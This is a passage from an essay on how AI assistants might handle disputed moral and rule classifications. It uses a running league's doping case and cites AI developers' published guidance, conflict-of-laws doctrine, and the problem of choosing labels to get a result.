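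AI developers' instructions to their models partly address this question. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic compares the model's position to a judge's, a mediator's or a civil servant's, since people in these roles serve those on different sides of moral divides. Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral words to loaded ones and not volunteer opinions on the most divisive issues. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec include a rule headed "Assume an objective point of view", under which a model should describe the significant views on a question fairly.

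Both documents were written for public controversies such as abortion, where the dispute is obvious. A loaded word such as "cheated" can settle the category without anyone noticing, so the instruction to prefer neutral words is probably the most useful of these for the runner's case.

Something like the following note would let the committee see the choice:

> The runner knowingly took a banned substance that gave no advantage and did no known harm. The right response depends on what the league intended the ban to do, which isn't in the rulebook. A warning seems enough if the ban was meant only to prevent unfair advantages, but a suspension is easier to justify if it was meant to keep runners' bodies or the sport clean. Some members may object mainly that the runner ignored a rule everyone else kept, and the rulebook has no guidance on how serious that is when nobody gains. If the committee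 can't decide today, a provisional suspension with an early hearing would keep each option open.

The note is short enough that a busy committee might read it, and it links each reading to a penalty, so the officials know what they are deciding. It should go to the whole committee, not only to the official who typed the request, since that official may already favour one reading.

However, an assistant that asked how to classify every late entry and muddy shoe would soon lose its users, and a system that tags thousands of messages an hour can't ask about each one. For routine work, the league could choose a default reading once, have the system record which reading it used, and let anyone affected ask for a review.

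### Choosing the label to get the result

People who know that the category decides the verdict have a motive to choose the category that suits them. Judges have long complained of this. In *Clark v. Clark* (1966), as Allarousse reports, the Supreme Court of New Hampshire refused to characterise the claim in an injury lawsuit, noting that the result would depend on whether a lawyer could recast it as a matter of contract or family law. In one case it cited, a rented car had crashed in another state, and the court treated the injured passenger's claim as a contract matter, which brought in a more favourable law.

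A runner's friend on the committee can likewise call the dose a paperwork error, while a rival calls it cheating. An AI assistant makes this easier, because an official can keep rewording the request until the assistant produces the preferred label, then present that label as the assistant's independent view.

When officials vote, whoever drafts the list of categories can influence the verdict more subtly. Suppose three of five officials think a runner's act was unfair, two because it gave the runner an advantage and one because it shirked a shared burden. If the rulebook lists unfairness as a single ground, the finding passes by three votes to two. If it splits unfairness into those two grounds, the first fails by three votes to two and the second by four to one, so the runner is cleared although no official has changed their mind.

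Nobody can prevent all of this, but the assistant can point out what a label would imply in other cases. If an official calls the useless dose a defilement, the assistant should ask whether that label also applies to the second runner, who swallowed the same substance in a contaminated supplement. Someone who calls the dose a paperwork slip should say whether a rival who did the same would also get a warning. An official who won't apply the label in those cases probably chose it for its result. The assistant can also keep a record of every classification it gave and the wording that produced it, so that the committee sees the four answers that came before the convenient one.

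Relabelling an act can be honest. A person may reject a harsh verdict because it shows that the category was a bad fit, and then look at the act again. The judges in Algiers may have felt sorry for a widow who would otherwise have lost her quarter, but their classification would still have been a reasonable reading of the Maltese code. Relabelling goes wrong when people stop looking for a better label as soon as they find one that favours their own side.

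### People who never accepted the scheme

Putting a community's own categories first seems fair when everyone affected belongs to the community, but much less so when the community applies those categories to people who had no part in them. Suppose the members of a running club believe that people of another faith defile the track, and ask an assistant to draft a rule that keeps them off it. By the club's classification, the rule prevents an impurity, so an assistant that always deferred to its users' classification would write it.

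Courts that apply foreign law can refuse a result that would offend the basic standards of their own legal system. Lawyers call this safeguard the public policy exception. The Model Spec has a rough equivalent. It tells models to state plainly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong, even if they stay balanced on other questions.

Any such limit leads to another dispute about categories, which is the problem it was meant to contain. Somebody has to decide whether keeping people off a track violates their rights or is a matter of religious practice. This objection is serious, but it applies more to a wide limit than a narrow one. Hardly anyone outside the club would struggle to classify its rule as discrimination, but reasonable people disagree about the runner.

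It also matters whether the person penalized agreed to the rules. The runner joined the league by choice, knew about the ban and would lose at most a season of amateur races, so the league has a strong claim to use its own categories. That claim is weaker if the runner is a child whose parents signed the form, or if the league reports the runner as a "cheat" to other clubs, which may use the word for something worse. An assistant could therefore defer to the league on the penalty but describe what the runner did, without labeling it, in anything it sends outside the league.

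A limit based only on harm would fail to protect some outsiders. Suppose a mining company wants to blast an uninhabited hillside that it owns. A people in the next valley buried their ancestors there and regard the hill as sacred. The company asks its assistant whether the blasting would wrong anyone. Nobody would be hurt, and the people's complaint belongs to a moral category that the company doesn't use, so an assistant that looked only for injury or theft would never mention them. The assistant would have to ask who else cares about the hill and pass on their objection in their own terms before the company decided.
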